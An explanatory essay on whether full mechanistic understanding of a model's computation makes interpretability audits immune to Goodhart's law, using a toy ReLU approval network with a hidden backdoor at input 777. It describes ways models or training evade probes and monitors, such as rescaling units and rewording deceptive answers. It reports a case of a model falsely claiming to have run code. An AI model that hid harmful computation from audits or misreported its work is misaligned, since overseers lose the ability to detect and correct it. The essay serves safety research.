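# The Argument That Full Mechanistic Understanding of an AI Model Cannot Be Goodharted

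## Interpretability audits and retraining until the audit is clean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Developers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line, so they mostly do not understand how the models work. They can test a model's behavior, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. Some developers therefore also examine a model's internals before they release it, and treat what they find as evidence about its safety.

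A developer who finds something bad inside a model will usually try to remove it by training the model further, then inspect the model again. After enough rounds the inspection comes back clean, but the bad computation may still be there in a form the inspection misses. One argument holds that a complete and correct description of the model's computation might avoid this problem.

### Weights, activations and hidden units

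A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets some of its numbers, called weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The network uses the weights to compute other numbers, called activations, for each input.

Much of the arithmetic happens in hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (which counts as one more weight) and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0:

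ReLU(x) = x if x > 0, and 0 otherwise.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so ReLU(5) = 5 and ReLU(−5) = 0. A unit that computes ReLU(n − 100) from a number n outputs 0 until n passes 100, and its output then rises by 1 each time n increases by 1. A unit that computes ReLU(n − 101) does the same one step later. After that, both outputs rise at the same rate, so for whole numbers the difference ReLU(n − 100) − ReLU(n − 101) acts as a switch that is 0 up to n = 100 and 1 from n = 101 onwards.

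Training changes the weights in small steps. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and a standard procedure works out which way to move each weight so that the loss falls a little. The loss usually depends only on the model's outputs, but a developer can also include a measurement of the model's activations, since these are numbers too.

### What an auditor can look at

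An interpretability audit checks a model's internals as well as its outputs and ends in a verdict such as "clean". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a write-up by another author, puts auditing first among the uses of interpretability. Olah was a leading interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Before deployment, the developer uses every available tool to see what the model has learned, and if it has learned something dangerous, discards it and tries again. To measure progress, Olah's team played an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, perhaps so that it labeled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to work out the alteration from the internals, without seeing the errors. According to the write-up, the plan helps as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

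The evidence for a verdict can come from a readout or from a mechanistic account. A readout is a measurement of a model's internals that tracks a property by correlation. The standard example is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. Write h for the list of activations at some point in the model while it processes one word. The probe computes a score

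z = w · h + b,

which means: multiply each activation by its own weight in the list w, add up the products, and add the constant b. A score above 0 counts as a detection. To find w and b, researchers collect examples with the property and examples without it, and a fitting procedure picks values that separate the two piles. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) the piles for a harmfulness probe held 750 harmful answers and 750 harmless ones. Its authors also tried probes that first pass the activations through ReLU units, so that the boundary between detection and no detection can curve.

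A probe can fit any pattern that separates its groups of training examples, whether or not the model uses that pattern to produce an answer. This is why the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes probes as detecting correlations, not causal variables. Probes are still useful. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating at the task. These probes are efficient enough to run in real time.

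A readout can also be text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, includes an audit that used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation pattern in words. An AI investigator used this tool to search transcripts for places where the decoded text differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. In one case, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively "in my runs". It could not run code in that session, and the text decoded from its activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". The findings also included unspoken awareness of being in an evaluation. Anthropic's staff reviewed the findings and judged that none pointed to significant misalignment. The activations came from an early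 snapshot of the model, so the verdict applied to weights that later training could still change.

A mechanistic account describes the steps by which a model turns inputs into outputs, in terms of the model's parts. Sharkey and colleagues call producing one reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the proposals. Researchers who build a probe start with a concept, such as deception, and look for something in the network that correlates with it, whereas reverse engineering starts with the network and may uncover parts that match no concept anyone had in mind. By the standard in Sharkey and colleagues' review, researchers understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

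Taken to its limit, that standard requires a full account, one that is right about every part of the model on every possible input. In the write-up, Olah hoped for something close to this, a kind of reverse compiler that turns a network into readable code that matches the model. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that the field had "considerable distance" to cover before it met most of its goals.

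Developers already rely on audit verdicts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models pose limited risk, partly because its alignment assessment makes it unlikely that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organizations, including Goodfire, that will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An independent auditor removes one source of bias, but the developer can still retrain the model after a bad verdict and ask for another.

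### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops measuring well when it is used as a target. For example, test scores partly reflect what pupils have learned. If teachers are paid by the scores, some will drill test-taking skills, which raises scores more than learning. If a teacher alters the marks, the scores no longer reflect learning at all. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the general case as a regulator who doesn't know enough to act on a goal directly and so admits only the cases that reach a threshold on some proxy measure.

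An audit with a pass mark fits that description. The developer's goal is a benign model, meaning one free of the harmful computation the audit looks for (what that should mean is disputed). The proxy is whatever the auditor measures inside the model, and the threshold separates a clean verdict from a bad one. If the auditor looks once and reports, the measurement is just evidence. Once the developer retrains until the verdict changes, or trains ten candidates and ships the one that passes, the verdict affects the choice of model. This creates selection pressure towards models that pass, and the danger is a false pass, a clean verdict on a model whose computation is harmful. The pressure can exist even if the audit is not part of the loss. A developer who retrains on fresh examples of good behavior and keeps the first version that passes applies the same pressure in a weaker form.

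Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal, all of which can occur here. If the developer picks the candidate with the lowest probe score, that score is low partly because of the probe's error on that candidate, as happens to some degree with any inexact measure. Stronger pressure may produce activations unlike anything in the probe's training data, where the old relation between score and harm no longer holds. Training may also lower the score directly without reducing the harm, as in the case of the altered marks. Or the model may have aims that conflict with the developer's and arrange to pass the audit. Only this last case requires a scheming model, since the others can arise just from a developer who keeps selecting or retraining for a lower score.

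Olah and his coauthors had suggested that people could use an interpretability interface to give a model feedback on how it reaches its decisions, but warned that optimizing the model to look right in the interface "may lead to the model fooling us". The 2026 probe study tested something close to this. It used a version of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, modified so that it no longer refused harmful requests. At each step the model wrote answers and the probe scored the activations behind them. Training pushed the scores below the detection boundary, while another term in the loss kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests. When the probe stayed fixed, the activations crossed the boundary and the model kept giving harmful answers. The study calls this an instance of Goodhart's law.

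They also softened it by refitting the probe as the model changed. Harmful answers became much rarer, and a probe trained from scratch afterwards could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. The model seldom refused outright. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, for example, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as a delicious dish. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had the same worry about monitors that become training targets, and also found that probes retrained after the optimization recovered high accuracy. So training against a readout does not always end in a false pass. Whether it does depends on the details, which are hard to check against the truth in a large language model because nobody has its full computation written down.

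### The approval network

A person can fully understand a small enough network, such as the approval network, which has five hidden units. Its input n is a whole number from 0 to 999, say the dollar amount of a requested payment. It outputs a number y and approves the payment when y is at least 1/2. The developer wants it to approve requests of up to 100 dollars and no others.

The benign version computes

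y = 1 − ReLU(n − 100) + ReLU(n − 101).

This is the two-unit switch from earlier, subtracted from 1, so y is 1 when n is 100 or less and 0 when n is 101 or more. It approves exactly the requests it should. The harmful version adds three more terms to y:

ReLU(n − 776) − 2·ReLU(n − 777) + ReLU(n − 778).

The three terms add up to 1 at n = 777 and to 0 at every other input. Up to n = 776, all three units output 0. At n = 777, ReLU(n − 776) is 1 and the other two units are still at 0, so the sum is 1. From n = 778 on, the sum is (n − 776) − 2(n − 777) + (n − 778), which cancels to 0.

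| n | Benign output | Added terms | Harmful output | Harmful version approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 | yes |
| 101 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | no |
| 776 | 1 − 676 + 675 = 0 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | no |
| 777 | 1 − 677 + 676 = 0 | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 | yes |
| 778 | 1 − 678 + 677 = 0 | 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 | 0 | no |
| 900 | 1 − 800 + 799 = 0 | 124 − 246 + 122 = 0 | 0 | no |

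The two versions agree on 999 of 1,000 inputs, so a tester who tries 100 different inputs at random has a one in ten chance of finding the one where they differ. The tester could quickly try all 1,000, but a language model has too many possible inputs for any computer to run through. The network is a fair stand-in for a language model only if we sometimes pretend that it can't be tested exhaustively.

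At n = 777, the activations of the five units in the harmful version are 677, 676, 1, 0 and 0. A probe would multiply those five numbers by its own weights and add a constant. A mechanistic account might be that the units ReLU(n − 100) and ReLU(n − 101) cut off approval above 100, and the other three add 1 at 777 and nothing anywhere else.

Suppose an auditor catches the harmful version and the developer retrains it. Retraining could set the multipliers on the three extra units (1, −2 and 1) to zero, which would leave the benign version. It could also change whatever the auditor measured and leave the spike in place. Which audits would push a developer from the harmful version to the benign one, and which could the harmful version pass?

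## The argument and its three premises

An auditor who works out what all five units of the harmful approval network do will find the approval at 777. If the developer retrains the network and the auditor works everything out again, the approval will be missing from the new account only if it is gone from the network. This is the main reason to think that nobody can Goodhart a full account. People who hold this view tend to state the argument in a sentence or two, which hides its three premises.

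**Premise 1 (coverage):** The account is right about every part of the model on every possible input.

**Premise 2 (renewal):** The auditor derives the account anew from each retrained model and checks it against that model.

**Premise 3 (verdict):** The auditor calls a model clean only if the computation in its account is benign.

**Conclusion:** Every model that passes the audit is benign, however the developer arrived at it.

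If a model passed, the verdict premise implies that the auditor had an account of a benign computation. Renewal implies that the account was of this model and not an earlier version, and coverage implies that the model computes exactly what the account describes. The model's computation is therefore benign.

### Why selection drops out

The premises imply that no model that would pass the audit is harmful. If they hold, a developer who ships only passing models will never ship a harmful one, whether the developer retrains once, trains ten thousand candidates, or uses the audit as a training loss. Stronger selection changes only which passing model the developer ships.

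Compare an audit that wrongly clears one harmful model in 1,000, at random. A developer who submits N harmful models gets at least one false pass with probability

1 − 0.999^N,

which is 0.1% for one model, about 63% for 1,000 models and more than 99.99% for 10,000. With an error rate of exactly 0, the probability stays at 0 for every N. Real audits don't err at random, and training that can follow an audit's mistakes would probably find them much faster than this.

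Computer scientists have relied on checks of this form for decades. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system kernel that publishes a safety policy and accepts a program from any source if it comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof, so it doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. *Odds Law* (2026) models the general situation as a game in which the verifier is fixed first and a generator then looks for wrong answers that the verifier will accept. Proof checkers remain reliable in this game because the limit on their false acceptances doesn't depend on where the proof came from. Learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers, often fail.

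*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system drew N answers and kept the one that a verifier rated highest. When the verifier checked answers by executing them, the true quality of the chosen answer kept rising with N and reached 0.83. When the verifier was a learned model, its scores kept rising, but true quality peaked near N = 512 and had fallen to 0.10 by N = 2,048.

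*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) fits a simple rule to damage of this kind during training:

damage ≈ β · s · u.

Here s is the verifier's error in ranking answers, and u is the share of training steps at which the verifier scored competing answers differently, giving training something to act on. The constant β is about 2.3 times larger for verifiers that overrate answers than for verifiers that underrate them. When s is 0, the damage is 0. The paper does not claim that its coefficients carry over to other settings, and the rule underestimated the damage by about half in one condition. These verifiers also grade answers, not a model's internals. The results support the form of the argument but are not evidence that anyone can meet its premises for a language model.

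### Seven evaluations settle the approval network

For the approval network, an auditor can meet the coverage premise by hand. Each ReLU unit is flat until it switches on and a straight line after that. Since y is a constant plus multiples of these units, it is straight between consecutive switching-on points. The harmful version's units switch on at 100, 101, 776, 777 and 778. The values of y at those five inputs and at the ends of the range, 0 and 999, determine its value at every other input in the range.

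| Stretch of inputs | y at the two ends | y in between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 1 and 1 | 1 throughout |
| 100 to 101 | 1 and 0 | no whole numbers in between |
| 101 to 776 | 0 and 0 | 0 throughout |
| 776 to 777 | 0 and 1 | no whole numbers in between |
| 777 to 778 | 1 and 0 | no whole numbers in between |
| 778 to 999 | 0 and 0 | 0 throughout |

So the network approves every amount from 0 to 100, plus 777, and nothing else. The auditor knows this without trying the other 993 inputs. The verdict is bad, and the developer can only change it by getting y at 777 below 1/2. Shrinking the three extra units' multipliers to 0.4, −0.8 and 0.4 would be enough, without removing the units, since y at 777 drops to 0.4. That leaves a small bump in the output, which is harmless if all that matters is which payments go through.

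The same network can get a false pass if a premise fails. Suppose retraining moves the spike, so that the three units now switch on at 430, 431 and 432 and the network approves 431. An auditor who skips renewal and reuses the old seven inputs gets 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which are the benign version's values, so the network passes. Reading the new weights would give the auditor a new list of inputs to check that includes 431.

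The coverage premise fails if the auditor correctly explains the two units that cut off approval above 100 but dismisses the other three as noise. The verdict premise can fail even when the explanation is perfect. The auditor might see that the network approves 777 and pass it anyway, believing that someone added 777 on purpose as a test code.

Renewal matters for language models because training changes what their parts do. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) calls this drift perhaps the most challenging problem for using interpretability during training, since tools fitted to an earlier version become outdated. New examples don't always fix this. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) studies verifiers that developers update with new outputs from the model they are training. Once training has removed most failures of some kind, the new outputs no longer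 show where the boundary between failure and success is, even if every label is correct. An auditor who derives the account from the weights doesn't need to have seen failures. For example, the auditor can find the units that switch on at 430, 431 and 432 even if no one has ever seen the network approve 431.

As with Necula and Lee's proofs, the developer or another AI system could supply the account, as long as the auditor's check would catch a wrong one.

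### Different outputs or different computation

People often sum up the argument by saying that a model can pass only by changing its behavior. This could mean changing its outputs or its internal computation.

The internals can change while the outputs stay the same. Retraining could replace ReLU(n − 776) with 2·ReLU(n/2 − 388), which is the same function of n. This halves the unit's activation, so a probe that uses it may give a different score, but the network still approves 777. Outputs can also change while the harm remains. The review *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026) describes models that change how they write their deceptive answers until a probe stops reacting, for example by presenting a hard-coded solution as good engineering. It distinguishes these from models whose activations come to represent deception in a way the probe misses. Both kinds of model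 are still deceptive.

The argument requires a change to the part of the computation that made it harmful. Halving an activation isn't enough, because a correct account of the new weights still contains the approval at 777. Whether the outputs must also change depends on the harm. In the approval network the harm is an output, so at least one output must change, though the other 999 can stay the same. If the auditor instead objects to how a model reaches its answers, say because it computes whether anyone is watching before it behaves well, the model could pass after a change that alters no output.

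### Would a complete table do as well?

One objection is that mechanistic understanding may add nothing, and that the immunity to Goodharting may come entirely from completeness. The auditor of the approval network succeeded by being right about all 1,000 inputs, but a table listing the output for each input would be too. A developer could retrain against that table forever without getting a false pass.

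For harms that consist in outputs, the objection is right about where the immunity comes from, but nobody can produce such a table for a language model. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different 20-token prompts. A machine that tried a billion billion prompts a second for ten billion years would try only about 3 × 10^35 of them.

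An auditor who understands a network's mechanism can cover inputs that nobody has tried. If the approval network accepted amounts up to 10^94 dollars, the table would need about 10^94 rows, but the auditor would still need only seven evaluations, with 10^94 in place of 999. The work depends on the number of bends in the output, not the number of inputs. Larger networks can have enormously many bends, which is one reason proofs about them get long. Understanding the mechanism therefore makes complete coverage conceivable, but it can still take a lot of work.

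The account doesn't have to be a single explanation of the whole model either. In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, a mathematician asked what would follow if researchers could explain a model on each small region of its data but had no explanation valid for all of it. That would be enough for coverage, provided the regions together leave no gaps. The approval network's table already has this form, with a separate straight line for each stretch. Showing that there are no gaps is much harder for a language model, because nobody has a list of its regions.

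### What the premises leave open

The argument so far covers only models that pass the audit, and the developer may never produce one. Retraining might remove one harmful computation and introduce another, or the developer might run out of money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the related point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that learning a medium-strength system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't. With a full account, a model that might have wrongly passed the audit would fail it, but the developer would still have to decide what to do next.

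Benign models can fail too, since the verdict premise only restricts when the auditor may say "clean". An auditor who fails every model satisfies it. More realistically, an auditor who can't fully explain a benign but complicated model has to fail it. The developer can respond by training models that are easier to explain, which is fine, or by persuading the auditor to accept a less complete explanation, which gives up coverage. If an audit that was meant to be complete ever wrongly passes a model, the second response seems a likely cause.

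A passing model may also be useless. A network that outputs 0 for every n approves no improper payments because it approves no payments at all. Some of the models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* had a milder form of this problem, answering harmful requests with placeholder text or with nothing. The developer needs ordinary tests of usefulness alongside the audit.

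### Olah, Hubinger, Yudkowsky and Byrnes

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes Olah's hope of turning networks into readable code, the closest early precedent for the coverage premise. It distinguishes this goal from that of research that only approximates what networks do in particular cases, and says that reaching it might mean inspecting every neuron. Olah was optimistic because better vision models seemed to have clearer concepts than weaker ones. Olah expected this trend to last until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien. The warning about models that only learn to look right comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and colleagues, 2018), which adds that training on interpretability feedback puts the techniques in an adversarial setting, and that the interfaces of the time could show only some aspects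 of a model's behavior.

Evan Hubinger, who wrote the 2019 account of Olah's views, separated these issues in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He calls transparency tools "robust-to-training" if they stay accurate even when developers train a model directly on the tools' output. The argument concludes that tools giving full mechanistic understanding would have this property. In Hubinger's example, developers penalize a model for appearing, according to the tools, to care about gold coins. If the tools are robust-to-training, the developers shouldn't end up with a model that still cares about gold coins but looks indifferent when examined with the tools.

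Hubinger also distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding some chosen piece of a model, such as one component. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain structure anywhere. Safety mostly requires worst-case transparency, since a developer wants to know that no part of the model is dangerous. Coverage is a very strong form of worst-case transparency, because an auditor who correctly understands every part can answer any such question.

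Hubinger writes that a developer with only best-case tools who found deception and changed the training to avoid it would have no reason to think it was "actually gone rather than just made undetectable." In 2022 Hubinger called progress on robust-to-training tools "essentially nonexistent", even for best-case properties. The proposed remedy was to understand the individual changes that training makes, so that researchers could see whether a change that made the model look more interpretable had actually made it more interpretable or had only exploited a flaw in the tools. This goes beyond renewal, which requires a new account of each finished model but not of the steps between them.

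Hubinger considers a deceptive model harder to guard against than the training procedure. Training proceeds by small local steps that people might learn to follow. A deceptive model, however, could adopt a simple plan, such as behaving well until something very weird happens, without knowing how the auditor's tools work. Similarly, the approval network behaves properly on every input except 777. Such a plan fails if the coverage premise holds, because "every possible input" includes the weird one.

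Hubinger puts worst-case, robust-to-training tools that work even on deceptive models at the top of the tree, and calls them the "holy grail". With them, developers could supposedly get any sort of model and would only have to decide what to ask for. This seems too strong, because tools that never wrongly pass a model don't guarantee that training will find a model that passes.

Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts pushes a model partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." This doesn't contradict the argument, because under the three premises there are no bad thoughts that the detector would miss. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that nobody is anywhere near meeting the premises, since *AGI Ruin* also says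 we have "no idea what's actually going on" inside these systems.

Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, takes a similar position in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that training language models on interpretability in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique". Byrnes makes an exception for interpretability so refined that problematic thoughts have "nowhere to hide", but he calls that a long shot.

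Byrnes also describes an exception that doesn't depend on a perfect audit. In Byrnes's view, the brain's beliefs and desires are stored in different places and learned in different ways. A reward based on reading the beliefs mainly changes the desires, so learning doesn't directly push the beliefs to become unreadable. Byrnes later added that if a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm comes up by chance, learning will still reinforce it. The design therefore weakens the selection pressure but doesn't remove the need for good coverage.

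A commenter in the thread *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) disputed the coverage premise. The thread discussed Goodfire's plan to split each training update into meaningful components and choose which to apply. The commenter said this would avoid the usual problem "if and only if" the developer knew and correctly interpreted all the components, but that nobody can do this, and the pressure goes into whatever the developer doesn't understand.

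Gao is more hopeful about the long run, but concedes that the field has no airtight definition of "full understanding" and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. One commenter on Gao's post argued that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it would invalidate the answer. The commenter thinks this is infeasible because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail. Another commenter thought ambitious interpretability might still resist obfuscation better than the alternatives. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that its team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems it could make measurable progress on.

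Researchers who want to train on internals today therefore plan for imperfect tools. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), treats the safety of such training as an open empirical question. Nanda worries most about repeatedly refitting a probe during training, which may produce models that are hard to probe at all. The Most Forbidden Technique review says that developers may train against some measure of alignment as long as they keep another, uncorrelated one for validation. A developer with a full mechanistic account of the model wouldn't need to hold out a measure and could train on the audit itself. Without such an account, the outcome depends on how each kind of measurement fails when a model is trained against it.

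## Why a readout can come clean while the computation stays the same

The formula for a linear probe's score, z = w · h + b, doesn't include what the model does with the activations h afterwards. The score is linked to harm only through the labeled examples used to fit w and b, so it may not indicate harm on inputs unlike those examples.

Take the harmful approval network and call its three extra units p, q and r:

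p = ReLU(n − 776), q = ReLU(n − 777), r = ReLU(n − 778).

Suppose researchers label 777 as harmful and a few hundred smaller amounts as harmless. A fitting procedure could settle on

z = p − 0.5.

Since p is 0 for every amount up to 776 and 1 at 777, this probe classifies its examples perfectly. But it also fires (scores above 0) on all 222 amounts from 778 to 999, which the network rejects. The unit p is active there too, but q and r cancel its effect on the output. No example included a canceled activation, so the fit didn't reflect cancellation.

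Probes on language models make similar mistakes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Both kinds of training prompt used alarming words. For example, a harmless prompt asked about killing a Python process and a harmful one about killing a person. On a second set of prompts, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of those that sounded harmful but weren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

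### Multiplying a unit by 0.1

Even a probe that is right on every input can stop working when the weights change. Suppose retraining goes further than the halved activation in the previous section, and multiplies p's incoming weight and constant by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10. The unit now computes ReLU(0.1n − 77.6), and the network adds 10 times that number to y. For any positive c,

ReLU(c·x) = c·ReLU(x),

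so the 0.1 and the 10 cancel, and y is the same for all 1,000 inputs.

At n = 777 the unit's activation drops from 1 to 0.1. It still contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 to y, and the network still approves the payment. The probe's score drops from 0.5 to 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so it no longer fires. The probe does fire at n = 782 and above, where the network behaves properly.

Better training examples wouldn't have helped. The probe

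z = p − 2q + r − 0.5

fires at 777 and nowhere else in the original network. After the rescaling it scores −0.4 at 777 and less than that everywhere else, so it never fires.

The opposite error is also possible. If the developer repairs the network by setting the outgoing weights of p, q and r to 0, the activations of those units don't change, so both probes still fire at 777 even though the network now rejects it.

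*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that this rescaling works for any unit in a fully connected ReLU network and any positive constant. Each unit can have its own constant, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out, so every such network belongs to an infinite family of networks that compute the same function. A loss that depends only on outputs is the same across the family. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) notes that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder a ranking of units by how much their activations vary, so it ranks units by their effect on the output, which rescaling doesn't change.

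### Frozen probes, refitted probes and new accounts

An auditor examining a retrained model can reuse the old probe, fit a new one, or work out the mechanism again. If the auditor reuses the old probe, w and b stay the same. To fit a new one, the auditor runs the labeled examples through the new model and fits w and b again. In the rescaled network, this might give z = p − 0.05, which fires at 777.

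Refitting only helps if the labeled examples include harmful cases. If they stop at 776, then p, q and r are 0 on all of them, and no fitting procedure can learn anything about those units. The labels can also be out of date. If the developer has repaired the network but the auditor still labels 777 as harmful, the refitted probe will fire on a harmless network.

An auditor who rederives the account works from the weights and needs no labels. The rescaled unit switches on where 0.1n = 77.6, which is still n = 776. The auditor therefore checks the same inputs, gets the same seven outputs, and reaches the same verdict.

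| What the auditor uses | Original harmful network | Rescaled harmful network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, z = p − 0.5 | fires at 777 | silent at 777 | fires at 777 |
| Probe refitted with the old labels | fires at 777 | fires at 777 | fires at 777 |
| Account derived again | approves 777 | approves 777 | rejects 777 |

### What ordinary training does to probes

Probes are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and shrinking p to a tenth keeps that order. So z = p − 0.5 has the same AUC before and after the rescaling, even though its classification of 777 has flipped. A high AUC after training therefore shows that the information is still there, but not that the old threshold still works. Wehner and Fritz suspected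 something similar in one of their experiments, where training seemed to lower all the scores but keep their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

Training can also ruin the order of a probe's scores. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) followed probes on models that were still training, with no term in the loss penalizing the probes' scores. Within 1,500 further steps, the probes were close to chance. Dingeto then fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using pairs of activations and no labels. The probes recovered fully in all nine cases, so the information had survived. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, so the activations had changed in a more complicated way than a rotation. Dingeto recommends recalibrating any probe that monitors a model in training.

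Other models have changed much less. Tsatsos applied each probe from a base model, unaltered, to two successors, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the original test prompts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found almost no rotation after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. The directions for three concepts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals (1 means identical), whether or not the model had been able to cheat. Tsatsos excluded models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely moved, so they couldn't test whether a probe survives change. A probe that still works after reinforcement learning may therefore show only that training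 barely changed that part of the model.

A probe can also keep working while the model's use of the information changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how six model families represent who wrote a text. Probes carried over between the base and final versions with little loss at the text positions, but less well at the last position, where the model forms its answer. An auditor who probed only the text positions would have missed the change.

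Wehner and Fritz found that training a model without a probe can make later probes less accurate than training with one does. They trained a small model to prefer the less toxic of two answers. When a text classifier chose the preferred answer, probes fitted from scratch afterwards reached an AUC of only 0.770. New probes reached 0.926 when a single probe had chosen the answer, and 0.992 when ten probes had. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 11% with the classifier, and to 14% or 15% with probes. They ran each condition once and call the results noisy, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But an auditor can't assume that a probe is reliable just because nobody trained against it.

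### Training on a probe's score

Some models trained against a probe have passed it while still misbehaving. Others have improved and remained readable, and the outcome seems to depend a lot on how the training is designed.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the answers of Gemma 3 12B, an open language model. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each flagged claim. Other probes graded the retractions and corrections, and these grades were part of the model's reward.

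With this system running, the model was 58% less likely to hallucinate, but most of that reduction depended on the monitor. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the model making fewer false claims unaided.

The probes picked out good corrections about as well on the trained model as on the original. However, during training the grading probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the new model's text. Changes to the new model's own activations couldn't affect its reward, so the model could raise its reward only by writing different text. This removes the route in the rescaling example, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about probes that run on the model being trained. Prasad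 and colleagues write that learning the behavior was easier than evading the probe in this case, and that further optimization might change that.

*Drop the Act* (2026) also used a frozen probe, to discourage a model from writing reasoning for show after it had settled on an answer. The model wrote less of this reasoning, and the probe's AUC stayed at 1.000 throughout. The probe therefore still ranked every positive example above every negative one, but the threshold separating them may have shifted.

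Refitting the probe during training has worked better than some researchers feared. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against a single linear probe raised a reasoning model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to 0.63, and training against a set of 16 raised it to 0.75. As with harmfulness, linear probes fitted afterwards could still detect dishonesty, with an AUC near 0.99. These probes were fitted to fixed texts labeled honest or dishonest, so their success shows that the model's activations still distinguish the two kinds of text. The researchers tested separately, by the model's behavior, whether it would write dishonest text.

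### Harder to fool than the good solution is to find

Nanda defends this research without assuming a perfect readout. Training tends to take the easiest route to a high reward. The readout has to be very robust if fooling it is the only route, but if there is also an honest one, the readout only has to be harder to fool than the honest route is to learn. Nanda adds that developers already train on imperfect measures of behavior, and sees no reason in principle to treat internals differently.

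*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a reason to expect this to work in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model cheats in 17 of 32 answers and an accurate probe catches 16 of them. Training then rewards 15 honest answers and one cheat, so at first nearly all of the reward strengthens honesty. According to the essay, putting the probe's score directly into the loss is riskier because training can then adjust the activations, which is usually easier than changing a complicated behavior. The essay also acknowledges that its argument probably fails against a superintelligence deliberately working to defeat the probe.

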